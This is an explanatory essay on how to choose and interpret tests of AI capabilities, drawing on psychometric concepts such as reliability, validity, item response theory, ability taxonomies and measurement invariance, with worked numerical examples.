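# Choosing tests to evaluate AI capabilities

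## What a test is and what its score is taken to mean

A test of AI capability is a set of questions or tasks given to an AI system under stated conditions, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and buyers use the scores to compare models, and governments consult them when planning for changes in work and schooling. The people who design and choose these tests draw on two traditions that developed largely separately. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has dealt with tests for people for over a century. Benchmarks, the fixed collections of problems on which computer scientists compare AI systems, came out of engineering. Both kinds of test are difficult to use because the score records answers to particular questions, and hardly anyone who reads the score cares about those questions.

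### One score, several claims

In 2023 researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gave language models some questions from PISA, its international survey of what 15-year-olds can do in reading, mathematics and science. GPT-4, which the company OpenAI had released that March, solved 85% of the reading questions, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 solved 73%, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the score still makes a good example because it looks so easy to understand. A reader might conclude from it, with growing boldness, that:

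1. GPT-4 gave answers that the markers counted as correct on 85% of these questions.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. It has good reading comprehension.
4. It reads better than the average 15-year-old.
5. It can cope with texts unlike those in PISA, such as a 60-page engineering report.
6. An office assistant built on it can read reports for me, and I need not check the results.

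Only the top line records something that happened, and even that depends on the marking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual way of breaking down such reasoning, which comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The reader goes from a performance to a score (scoring), from the score to all similar questions (generalisation), from there to performance in the real setting (extrapolation), and then to a decision. Each step needs its own evidence. If the reading set held 100 questions, chance in the selection of questions would put a margin of about seven points either way on the claim about similar questions, and a longer set would narrow it. But adding PISA questions, however many, would not help an office manager learn how the model handles a long report whose appendix contradicts its summary.

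OECD researchers found that both models scored above the student average in reading and science, but in mathematics GPT-4 answered 40% of the tasks, compared with 51% for students. To conclude from the reading scores that the models read better than students, one has to assume that equal scores mean equal ability in people and machines, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the steps of an inference can each be well supported and still not connect. One study may cover a bare model that answers questions about a supplied text, and another a finished product whose output a lawyer reviews. Both concern "legal work", but the first result may not support the second. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up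 real documents. Outside researchers tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Constructs, abilities, skills and tasks

A construct is an attribute that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reading comprehension. They observe answers to items, the single questions or problems that make up a test. Reading comprehension is also an ability, a general capacity that shows in many different tasks, as is spatial reasoning. A skill is a learned competence in something specific, such as programming in Python. Hernández-Orallo writes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that abilities let people acquire and use skills, and that abilities stay fairly stable through much of adult life, whereas people learn skills and forget them. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge. Summarising a report is a task, and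 like most tasks it requires several abilities.

A machine can succeed at a task without the ability that a person would need for it. Hernández-Orallo points out that computers overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach. Anyone who had taken the chess result as evidence of a general ability at strategy games would have expected computers to reach human level at Go much sooner.

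### The main families of human test

Psychologists use ability tests to measure general capacities. The best-known example, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, groups its subtests under verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. They use developmental tests to check a child's progress through expected stages, often to detect a disability early. The Bayley scales, for children up to three and a half, have a mental scale, a motor scale and a rating of behaviour.

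Achievement tests cover what people have learned, usually at school. Examples are the SAT, which American colleges use in admissions, and PISA. OECD (2026) reports that 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA's 2025 round, and that average reading scores across OECD countries had fallen by 28 points since 2015. The OECD equates that fall to about a year and a half of learning. This conversion is based on how students progress through school, so it can't be applied to a language model's score.

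A licensing exam ends in a decision to admit or refuse. For a driving licence, many countries test reaction time, eyesight and knowledge of the rules, then test the candidate in a real car. In the Angoff method of setting a pass mark, which Peh and colleagues describe, judges estimate the chance that a minimally competent candidate would get each item right. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each item. A pass therefore means that the candidate scored at least as well as the judges would expect of a borderline practitioner, and the same applies when a company announces that its model has passed a professional exam. In medicine, examiners may also fail a candidate for certain critical errors, regardless of the other marks.

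In a work sample test, the candidate does a realistic piece of the job and someone judges the product. Germany's vocational system has a test for manufacturing technicians in which candidates spend several hours building a working module from technical drawings and discussing the work with examiners. Work samples are among the better predictors of job performance, although Peh and colleagues note that estimates vary between reviews. But performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a dependable score requires many tasks, and each is slow and expensive.

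### Reliability

Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$X = T + E, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

If observed scores have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, reliability is 0.8. Testers estimate reliability by giving the same test twice, by giving two equivalent versions, by comparing one half of the items with the other, or, where marking takes judgement, by having two people mark the same answers. Adding items raises reliability, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If a test with reliability ρ is made k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula gives its new reliability as ρₖ = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). A reliability of 0.6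 rises to 0.75 at twice the length and 0.86 at four times.

Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on which models take the test. If the error variance is still 20 but the test is given only to five leading models whose true scores have a variance of 5, reliability drops to 0.2. The ranking of those five is then mostly noise, although the test would still separate strong models from weak ones well.

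With AI systems it is also unclear what counts as a repetition. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, cite personality questionnaires on which a change that people would barely notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, could substantially alter a language model's answers. A paraphrase may shift scores up or down at random, which is a problem of reliability, whereas an instruction to play a certain character may raise them consistently, in which case the test may be picking up a second construct that nobody meant to measure. Wang and colleagues also ask whether a model that behaves very differently under different instructions is one test taker or a population of them. They suggest comparing how much its behavior varies with how much behavior varies within and between people, but regard the matter as open.

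### Validity

A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, because its readings are consistent. Validity concerns what the readings mean. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American associations in education, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), gives the standard definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME have been inviting their members' comments on a revision.

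Textbooks used to list several types of validity, which the *Standards* treat as kinds of evidence for one conclusion. For a reading test, content evidence comes from experts who compare the items with the domain, checking for example whether the passages include tables, arguments and instructions or only stories. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, so multiple-choice scores should rise and fall with marks for essays about the same kind of text. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of something else, such as logical reasoning. If the reading test agrees as closely with the logic test as with the essays, it is hard to argue that it measures reading in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Criterion evidence is a relation between scores and an outcome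 that people care about for its own sake, such as the number of errors in summaries of real reports.

Tests commonly go wrong in two ways. A test can leave out part of the construct, as when a reading test uses only one-page passages. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when pupils fail a mathematics item because they cannot follow the English. Outside factors can also raise scores. For example, a model may score well without comprehending anything because its training data included the questions and answers, a problem AI researchers call contamination.

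Validity depends on how a test's score is interpreted and used, not on the test alone. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course is not evidence that it can be used to judge their teachers, so the *Standards* call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Similarly, GPT-4's 85% may be much better grounds for a claim about PISA questions than for one about office reports.

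Some theorists reject this view. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts Kane's position with that of Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that validity belongs to the test itself and that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. Others complain that the official definition combines what a score means with what people do with it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that meaning and use form one idea because designers build a test for a purpose and researchers have to check it against that purpose. The official view seems the better guide for choosing AI tests, since people routinely quote benchmark scores for purposes the designers never considered. Borsboom's requirement still matters when the claim is about an ability itself. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether anything inside a language model corresponds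 to reading comprehension as psychologists conceive it.

### Item response theory

A plain count of correct answers weights every item equally. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, gives the chance that a particular test taker gets a particular item right. In the two-parameter version that chance depends on the taker's ability θ (theta), the item's difficulty b and its discrimination a:

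$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which 0 is usually the average of a reference group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The item's discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

Take a test taker with θ = 1 and two items, both with a = 1.5. The easy item has b = −1. The exponent is −1.5 × (1 + 1) = −3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and the chance of success is 1/1.05, or 95%. The hard item has b = 2. Here the exponent is −1.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and the chance is 1/5.48, or 18%. A stronger taker does better on both, but by very different amounts:

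| Item | Difficulty b | Chance at θ = 1 | Chance at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 95% | 99% |
| Hard | 2 | 18% | 50% |

The easy item barely separates the two takers. In this model, an item adds a²P(1 − P) to the precision of the ability estimate, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total precision. For the stronger taker, forty items like the easy one give a standard error of about 1.0, as large as the gap between the two takers, while forty like the hard one give about 0.2. The same arithmetic explains saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

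Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses. A floor of 25% raises the weaker taker's chance of answering the hard item correctly from 18% to 39%.

Wang and colleagues see three advantages for evaluating AI. Given an item's difficulty and discrimination, the formula predicts how likely a system is to answer it correctly, even if the system has never tried it. Evaluators can also compare systems that took different items, provided earlier data place all the items on one scale. This lets them retire questions that may have leaked into training data. Finally, they can test each system with fewer items by choosing ones near its level. But these statistical models assume that answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed. Several questions about one passage, which are common in reading tests, break that assumption. Peh and colleagues recommend treating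 such a group of questions as a single unit.

### Benchmarks and the OECD workshop

AI researchers developed their tests for another reason. A programmer can check ordinary software against a description of how it should work, but Hernández-Orallo explains that an AI system usually has no such description, so researchers have to try it out. They published collections of problems as challenges and competed on them. Hernández-Orallo grants that this drove the field forward, but it also produced a cycle called "challenge-solve-and-replace". The Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012 is a typical case. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy will not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? The designers expected that answering such questions would require common sense. Several systems then did very well by exploiting statistical quirks in the wording. Researchers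 built a much larger replacement called Winogrande, and new language models soon scored well on that too.

Wang and colleagues observe that most benchmark designers add up the correct items and that few say precisely what the total measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still finds that validity has had little attention and that benchmark documentation leaves implicit the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues consider even BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks including some in medicine, insufficient for judging a general medical assistant, because the assistant's users will bring situations that no one listed in advance. They want evaluators to measure constructs rather than performance on a list of tasks, though they accept that for one narrow job, such as driving a car, it is reasonable to test the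 job itself.

In October 2020, the OECD brought psychologists and computer scientists together to work on this problem at an online workshop on "Skills and Tests". The workshop was part of a project the OECD launched in 2019 to track what AI and robots can do and what that means for work and education. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, which collects the experts' papers, describes the task as identifying which capabilities to assess and which tests to use. Révai, Staneva and Baret, who set out the project's aims, wanted measures that were valid, reliable and meaningful. By "meaningful" they meant that a policy maker with no knowledge of AI could see the likely implications.

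*Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, by Elliott, recounts how experts persuaded the organisers to give up their hope of finding one comprehensive list of capabilities with matching tests. Every test samples some capabilities and assumes others. Human tests can leave out common sense because nearly every adult has it, but a machine may not. The experts also disagreed over whether to test capabilities separately or through whole tasks. A system that fails a whole task may lack one capability or may be unable to combine those it has, and only separate tests can show which. Elliott proposed using several kinds of test together. For language, he suggested a vocabulary test, the Winograd schemas, a PISA reading task with a written answer, and the German technicians' work sample, in which candidates have to explain a job while they do it.

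## Stating the question and naming the ability to be tested

Elliott advises combining several kinds of test, but the tester still has to choose which ones, and that choice depends on the decision the results will inform. A buyer comparing two models, a ministry forecasting employment and an engineer looking for the cause of an error may all say they want to know how well a system handles language, but they need different tests.

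### The decision behind the test

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs need tests of whole, untidy pieces of work. According to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, people who use AI at work still mostly give it only part of a task, and a change in that habit would signal larger disruption to come. Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks itself, notes that most benchmarks consist of narrow problems such as fixing a bug or writing a report. Among the broader tests, MirrorCode requires a model to write a large software package from scratch, though under highly structured conditions. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the AI's work against a human's. Andon Café is an actual café that an AI agent owns and runs. The results of such realistic tests can be hard to interpret, because a single café may fail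 due to a bad location, and Epoch AI expects that tests of this sort may take the form of repeated case studies.

A buyer has to consider which abilities developers have worked on. Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, concentrate limited resources on a few central domains such as coding and neglect many others. If so, two models could score the same on well-known benchmarks but differ widely at other tasks, such as checking insurance claims. A buyer who wants a claims assistant should compare the models on claims that are hard enough to show a difference between them.

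Before deploying a system in a business, a manager needs to know what it may do later as well as what it does on the day of the test. If the system improves with practice, a test of its first attempts may not show everything it can learn to do. Epoch AI's EBR-bench checks for this by having models play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, models played tolerably from the start and improved little, if at all, with repetition. A system may also be able to do more when it thinks for longer. Because an amount of computing that is impractical today may soon be practical, the tester should allow more of it than ordinary users would. The average score also matters less for a deployment decision than it does to someone choosing which system to buy. A customer service agent that handles 98% of refunds correctly may still be unfit if it sends the other 2% to the wrong people.

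To diagnose a weakness, testers compare results on tasks that differ in one respect. For example, an engineer might suspect that models program well only in languages with a lot of code in their training data. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones, which is evidence against this.

Finally, tracking progress requires a scale that stays fixed while models improve and old tests saturate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and watches its trend for signs that progress has sped up. The index is less useful to buyers and engineers, because nobody has yet worked out how much practical work a point represents.

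Testers can make a habit of settling the purpose first. Avrin's *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities* describes how LNE does this. LNE is a French testing laboratory that has carried out more than 950 evaluations of AI systems since 2008. The client, who has the business need and pays for the evaluation, defines the task. The laboratory then checks whether it can score the results objectively, obtain suitable data and compare the competing systems. A written plan specifies the task, the characteristic to measure, the scoring formula, the test data and the software.

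### Ability or task

The next choice is between testing an ability and testing a task. Hernández-Orallo favours abilities, for several reasons besides the chess example. When he wrote in 2021, robots had been cleaning floors in homes for years, but none could properly clean a table full of objects. He also expects tasks to change faster as AI changes the jobs they belong to, so any list of tasks will become outdated. Once a task is on a published list, developers can build a system that does only that task. He makes an exception for standardised tasks such as driving.

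Avrin distinguishes two kinds of benchmark and would use both. A functionality benchmark tests one self-contained capability that is of no use alone, such as a robot working out where it is. A task benchmark tests something useful in itself, such as finding an object and fetching it, and lets the robot use any method. Fetching involves locating itself, mapping, navigating, avoiding obstacles, perceiving, identifying the object and grasping it. If a robot managed each of those seven steps 95% of the time, and failures were independent, it would complete the whole task about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). A robot with those component scores that fetched the object only 40% of the time would probably have a fault in how the parts work together, which neither kind of benchmark would reveal on its own.

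This method assumes that an engineer can take the system apart, or at least send inputs to one part of it. Avrin concedes that systems trained end to end, as a single whole, may not allow it. His example is a dialogue system trained this way, in which nobody can separately measure how well it recognises the names of people and places. If a tester asks a modern language model to list the names in a text, the result measures how the whole model does on that request, and the model may handle names differently when it answers a customer. An ability test for such a model is a set of small tasks, chosen so that success depends mostly on one ability.

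When the use is known, there is a good case for testing the task itself. Rüschoff, in *Competence assessment in German vocational education and training*, points out that a completed task is meaningful in itself. If an apprentice builds a working machine part, we can see its value without a theory of mental abilities. A high score on an intelligence test, by contrast, matters only because people who score well also tend to succeed at other complex problems. Rüschoff thinks that an AI trained on the test's questions would score well without having that wider success. Ackerman, another contributor to the OECD volume, calls human ability testing fundamentally mismatched with the question of whether AI can replace people, because psychologists developed it to predict how individuals will differ in learning and job performance.

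Rüschoff accepts that an AI's performance on one task is only weakly linked to its performance on another. This hardly matters to the office manager in the earlier example, who knows exactly what the assistant is for. The manager would learn more from having someone check its summaries of a few dozen of the firm's own reports than from any test of reading ability. A government that wants to know which jobs AI might affect in five years can't list the tasks in advance, so it has more reason to measure abilities, despite the doubts about what ability tests measure in a machine.

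### Where the names of human abilities come from

To test an ability one has to decide what counts as one. Psychologists did this mostly by factor analysis, a way of explaining the correlations among many test scores by a smaller number of underlying factors. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one school-like test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that each score has a general part and a part specific to the test:

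$$z_j = \lambda_j g + e_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a person's standardised score on test j, g is the general factor, $e_j$ is the part of the score specific to that test, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

In an invented example, vocabulary and reading tests each have a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, g, and two spatial puzzles each have a loading of 0.6. A model with only g predicts a correlation of 0.49 between the verbal tests, 0.36 between the puzzles, and 0.42 between any verbal test and any puzzle. If the verbal tests instead correlate at 0.70 and the puzzles at 0.60, while the correlations between verbal tests and puzzles are 0.42 as predicted, then each pair shares something beyond g, and the analyst adds a verbal factor and a spatial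 one.

In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone gave college students a broader range of tests and found seven factors of this narrower kind: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Later researchers reconciled the two results by arranging the factors in levels, as Kyllonen recounts in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*. In 1966 John Horn and Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they take in from their culture. John Carroll then reanalysed 460 sets of test correlations from nearly a century of research and in 1993 published a three-level hierarchy. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model merges his hierarchy with Horn and Cattell's.

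At the top of CHC is the general factor, which accounts for 30–70% of the differences between people on any given test. Below it are about ten broad abilities: fluid and crystallised intelligence, quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed and reaction speed. The bottom level has some 80 narrow abilities, each tied to particular tests. Induction, for example, is a narrow ability under fluid intelligence. Psychologists often measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and supplies the missing one. A test of visual processing might ask people to imagine painting a wooden cube red, cutting it into 27 smaller cubes and counting those with exactly one red side. (There are six.)

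The hierarchy is less certain than a diagram makes it look. Carroll relied partly on his own judgement to decide which factors from different studies were the same. Critics think CHC has too many abilities, and that a separate score for each is often unjustified because the general factor accounts for so much of the variation in scores. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival model, said that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". Kyllonen still considers the middle level useful for AI, since a century of data supports both the abilities and the tests. He would add emotional intelligence and collaboration, and give less weight to processing speed. Psychologists measure processing speed by timing people on easy questions, which would reveal little about a machine.

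### Why the groupings may not hold for machines

Factor analysis groups tests by how people differ on them, so an ability that nearly every adult has, such as common sense, does not show up as a factor. Hernández-Orallo adds that it can group quite different abilities just because they go together in humans, and separate similar ones because they involve different genes or parts of the brain. Vocabulary tests can indicate reasoning ability in people because the two tend to go together, possibly because people work out the meanings of many words from context. A program with a dictionary would get full marks on such a test without reasoning.

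Researchers have looked for the same structure in AI. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats tasks as test items and language models as test takers, but stresses that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises work by Ilić and Gignac, who found that benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another and that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the general factor explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of people.

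The high figure is weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems. The models Krakauer analysed span several years of rapid improvement, and the late ones do much better than the early ones at everything. A sample of children aged 4 to 16 would also yield a very strong general factor, because the older ones are better at nearly all tests. Scores could also correlate because models learn from overlapping text and companies work to raise their scores on the same known benchmarks. When Krakauer analysed shorter periods using four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for four models from September 2024 on, after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Epoch AI treats the cause of the correlations as an open question, because companies may be improving every domain at once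 through separate efforts.

People and models can arrive at their scores in very different ways even when there is a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed the factor in 156 models and then gave ten models some tests from neuropsychology. In one test, the taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already ruled out. Psychologists use it to measure working memory, which includes both holding information in mind and using it. Eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and did almost perfectly once they could see their past moves. Several models scored close to zero on that version, even though they had the full record of moves throughout.

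Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble using information they have been given. The models' trouble may come partly from reading pictures, since GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. Either way, a single score for "working memory" would hide the difference between people and models. The sample of people was small, and stronger models have since come out, so the size of the gap matters less than the fact that people and models had trouble with different parts of the same human ability.

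### A list for people and machines

In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold published a list of abilities meant to apply to both. They merged categories from human psychology, research on animal cognition and the main areas of AI. To decide whether two candidates were one ability or two, they asked whether a system or component, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. If so, they kept them apart, as far as a manageable list allowed. They ended up with 14:

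| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Memory processes | Storing information and finding it again when needed |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving and handling things, in physical or virtual space |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, symbols and movement in images |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, music and other sounds, even in noise |
| Attention and search | Picking out what matters and ignoring the rest |
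| Planning and acting | Foreseeing consequences and choosing a course of action |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding and producing language or other meaningful content |
| Communication | Exchanging information with others in a suitable form |
| Emotion and self-control | Understanding others' emotions and managing one's own |
| Navigation | Moving oneself or an object safely from place to place |
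| Conceptualisation and learning | Generalising from examples, instructions and demonstrations |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing conclusions from numbers, probabilities and logic |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend |
| Metacognition | Judging one's own abilities, limits and chances of success |

Applied to reasoning, the rule separates two abilities that Carroll's hierarchy groups together. The hierarchy places induction (inferring a general rule from examples) and deduction (working out what given statements imply) under fluid intelligence, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. It is easy to find machines that have only one of them. A classical theorem prover deduces without learning anything from examples, while a program that sorts photographs learns from examples but can't follow an argument.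 The list of 14 therefore puts generalising from examples and logical inference in separate rows. It omits processing speed, which Hernández-Orallo does not regard as a proper ability.

The test of conceivability is loose, because with enough ingenuity one can imagine a machine that does almost anything while failing at almost anything else. The length of the list therefore reflects convenience as well as theory. Google DeepMind's later list has ten faculties, and the OECD settled on nine indicators. The boundaries between abilities can also be hard to apply. Avrin considers a farm robot that has to plan its movements to remove the most weeds in the least time, and can't say whether this is quantitative reasoning, planning or navigation.

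Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow for this by letting one task draw on several abilities. Their list comes with questions for deciding which abilities a task requires. Summarising a long engineering report, for example, requires comprehension and expression, attention to the passages that matter, some quantitative reasoning if the tables contradict the text, and enough metacognition to flag a doubtful figure. It does not require navigation. A tester who goes through the list ends up with a short set of abilities to examine and a reason for each.

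### Four tests of language

Elliott sorts possible tests along two dimensions. One is where the test comes from: human psychology and education, or AI research into capabilities that machines lack and human tests take for granted. The other runs from single capabilities to real tasks that combine many. His four language tests fall at different points:

| Test | Origin and level | What the taker does | What a high score leaves open |
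|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary test | Human, single capability | Gives or chooses the meanings of words | Whether the taker follows connected text |
| Winograd schemas | AI research, single capability | Works out what a pronoun refers to | Whether common sense or a quirk of wording led to the answer |
| PISA reading task | Human, several capabilities | Weighs up three texts and writes a comment | Whether the taker can use language in the middle of practical work |
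| Technician's work sample | Human, real task | Builds a machine module and discusses the work | How the taker would do in another trade |

Greiff and Dörendahl describe the reading task, from PISA's 2018 round, in which students evaluate three texts on space exploration and then write a comment on its benefits. Students have to understand each text, compare the texts and express a view, so a tester can't tell from a weak comment which step went wrong. The vocabulary test and the schemas help to narrow that down. If a system does well on both but writes a poor comment, it probably has trouble weighing up the texts or composing a reply, and the tester can examine those next. A system might also write a good comment and still get the pronouns in the schemas wrong, so the simpler tests are worth giving either way.

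The work sample needs more care, because most of its marks are for something other than language. According to Rüschoff, candidates have six and a half hours to build a module that is part of a disk separator. Building and inspection account for 85% of the marks for the assignment, a test protocol for 10% and the discussion for 5%. A candidate could therefore score 95% without speaking, and a language model would fail however well it spoke because it could not build the module. A tester who wants evidence about language should report the discussion marks separately or change the task. Epoch AI suggests a suitable task, which is to see whether AI could talk a less skilled technician through repairing a broken machine. The model would then have to describe parts it cannot touch to someone who may misunderstand.

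## Deciding whether a test written for people can be used

Psychologists and examiners wrote three of Elliott's four language tests for people. A language model will get a score on any of them, but the score alone does not show whether the test measures the same thing in the model as in a person. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

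### Measurement invariance

Anyone who concludes from PISA scores that GPT-4 read better than students is assuming measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993. A test has this property if the chance of each score depends only on the taker's ability, whatever group the taker belongs to:

$$P(X \le x \mid \theta, g) = P(X \le x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for all } x, \theta, g$$

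Here X is the score, θ is the ability and g is the group. One group may score higher on average if its members are more able, but two test takers of equal ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they are in.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a numeracy test has two kinds of item. Table items give figures in typed rows, and gauge items show similar figures on drawings of dials. An average adult gets 60% of each kind right. A certain language model gets 95% of the table items right but only 25% of the gauge items. Their expected scores on three versions of a 20-item test would be:

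| Version of the test | Average adult | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 table items, 10 gauge items | 12 | 12 |
| 15 table items, 5 gauge items | 12 | 15.5 |
| 5 table items, 15 gauge items | 12 | 8.5 |

All three versions are equally hard for people, so a designer who had tried them only on people could pick any of them. The model scores exactly average on the first, well above average on the second and well below average on the third. No single level of ability describes this model. Under the item response formula, with a discrimination of 1 for every item, it performs like a person about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the table items and like a person 1.5 below average on the gauge items.

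Psychologists often check for invariance with a linear model of each item:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \theta + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading λ is how much the score on item i rises with each unit of ability, α is a constant and ε is noise. Researchers fit the equation to each group's answers and check whether the estimates differ. Invariance can also hold in part. If two groups have the same loadings but different constants, an extra unit of ability raises scores equally in both, but one group scores higher at the same ability. A tester could then compare two models or two people, but not a model with a person.

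The check requires a sample from each group, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of AI models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard of about 4,500 language models. Many of these derive from a handful of originals, so a sample of them would be full of closely related models.

### The objections of 2021

The OECD's 2021 volume contains two sets of objections to giving AI systems human tests. Hernández-Orallo lists six reasons against it:

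1. Designers calibrate a human test on a particular population, and invariance may fail outside it. It can fail even between adults and children.
2. People are agents with bodies, while many AI systems are only components, such as a module that recognises speech.
3. One person can take many tests. When people say that "AI" has solved two tests, two different systems may have done it.
4. Developers can build a system for a particular test, using their own knowledge of it or training data chosen to suit it.
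5. The abilities of people and machines overlap only in part, and AI brings new ones.
6. People and AI systems use different amounts of data, computing power and other resources, and reports of AI results often leave out the human labour behind them, such as labelling data.

His main example is the IQ test. Whenever researchers obtained a type of IQ problem, they produced a system that excelled at it but could do nothing else. Producing these systems took less and less time, though more and more computing.

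In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis draws four conclusions about testing from the differences between people and computers.

Examiners calibrate the difficulty of their questions on people, and the calibration may not hold for a program. An earlier program might have been able to answer what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York school exam, but not whether a person can fold a watermelon. Programs were also sensitive to changes that no person would notice. In one experiment, an accidental space at the end of a line made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

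Like Elliott, Davis warns against taking ordinary human abilities for granted. Exams do not reward the answer "I don't know", and at most the marking removes the benefit of guessing. At work, it can be very important for a system to recognize the limits of its knowledge. AI programs also sometimes make grotesque errors, and a test will probably miss them if they are rare. If a system gives a disastrous answer to one question in 1,000, a 100-question exam has a 90% chance of finding none. The tester would need about 3,000 answers without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

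Many of the examples in the two chapters are now out of date, but something usually remains of the argument:

| Example in the 2021 volume | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems passed different tests | One language model can take exams in dozens of subjects | Developers can still train a general model on material close to a known test |
| In 2016 no program came near passing a fourth-grade science exam | Programs did well on school science by 2019 | Success may not extend beyond the exam's kind of question |
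| A program might explain melting iron but not know whether a watermelon folds | Chatbots answer both questions | Questions equally hard for people may be very unequal for a model |
| A stray blank space made GPT-3 fail | Leading models cope with typing errors | Reversing the answer options still changed many models' answers in 2025 |
| GPT-3 continued a story about sour lemonade with the founding of a cremation association | Later models continue such stories sensibly | Rare, serious errors escape a short test |
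| A translation program could not answer a question in French | Chatbots translate and answer | Abilities that go together in people may come apart in a machine |

Part of the problem goes away as models improve. If the model in the invented example answered every table and gauge item correctly, it would score 20 on all three versions, and the choice between them would not matter. But the test would then be saturated, and a tester would still not know how the model handles anything the items leave out.

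### Evidence from personality and attitude questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues argue more generally that a test calibrated on people must be validated on models before a model's score can be read as a measurement of the same human trait. They call skipping this step an ontological error. Their own evidence comes from a personality questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves. It measures five broad traits, including open-mindedness, for which one statement is "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things".

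In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When scores are standardised and the traits are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36%. Sühr and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. The loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation, and the item did not load strongly on any other trait. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

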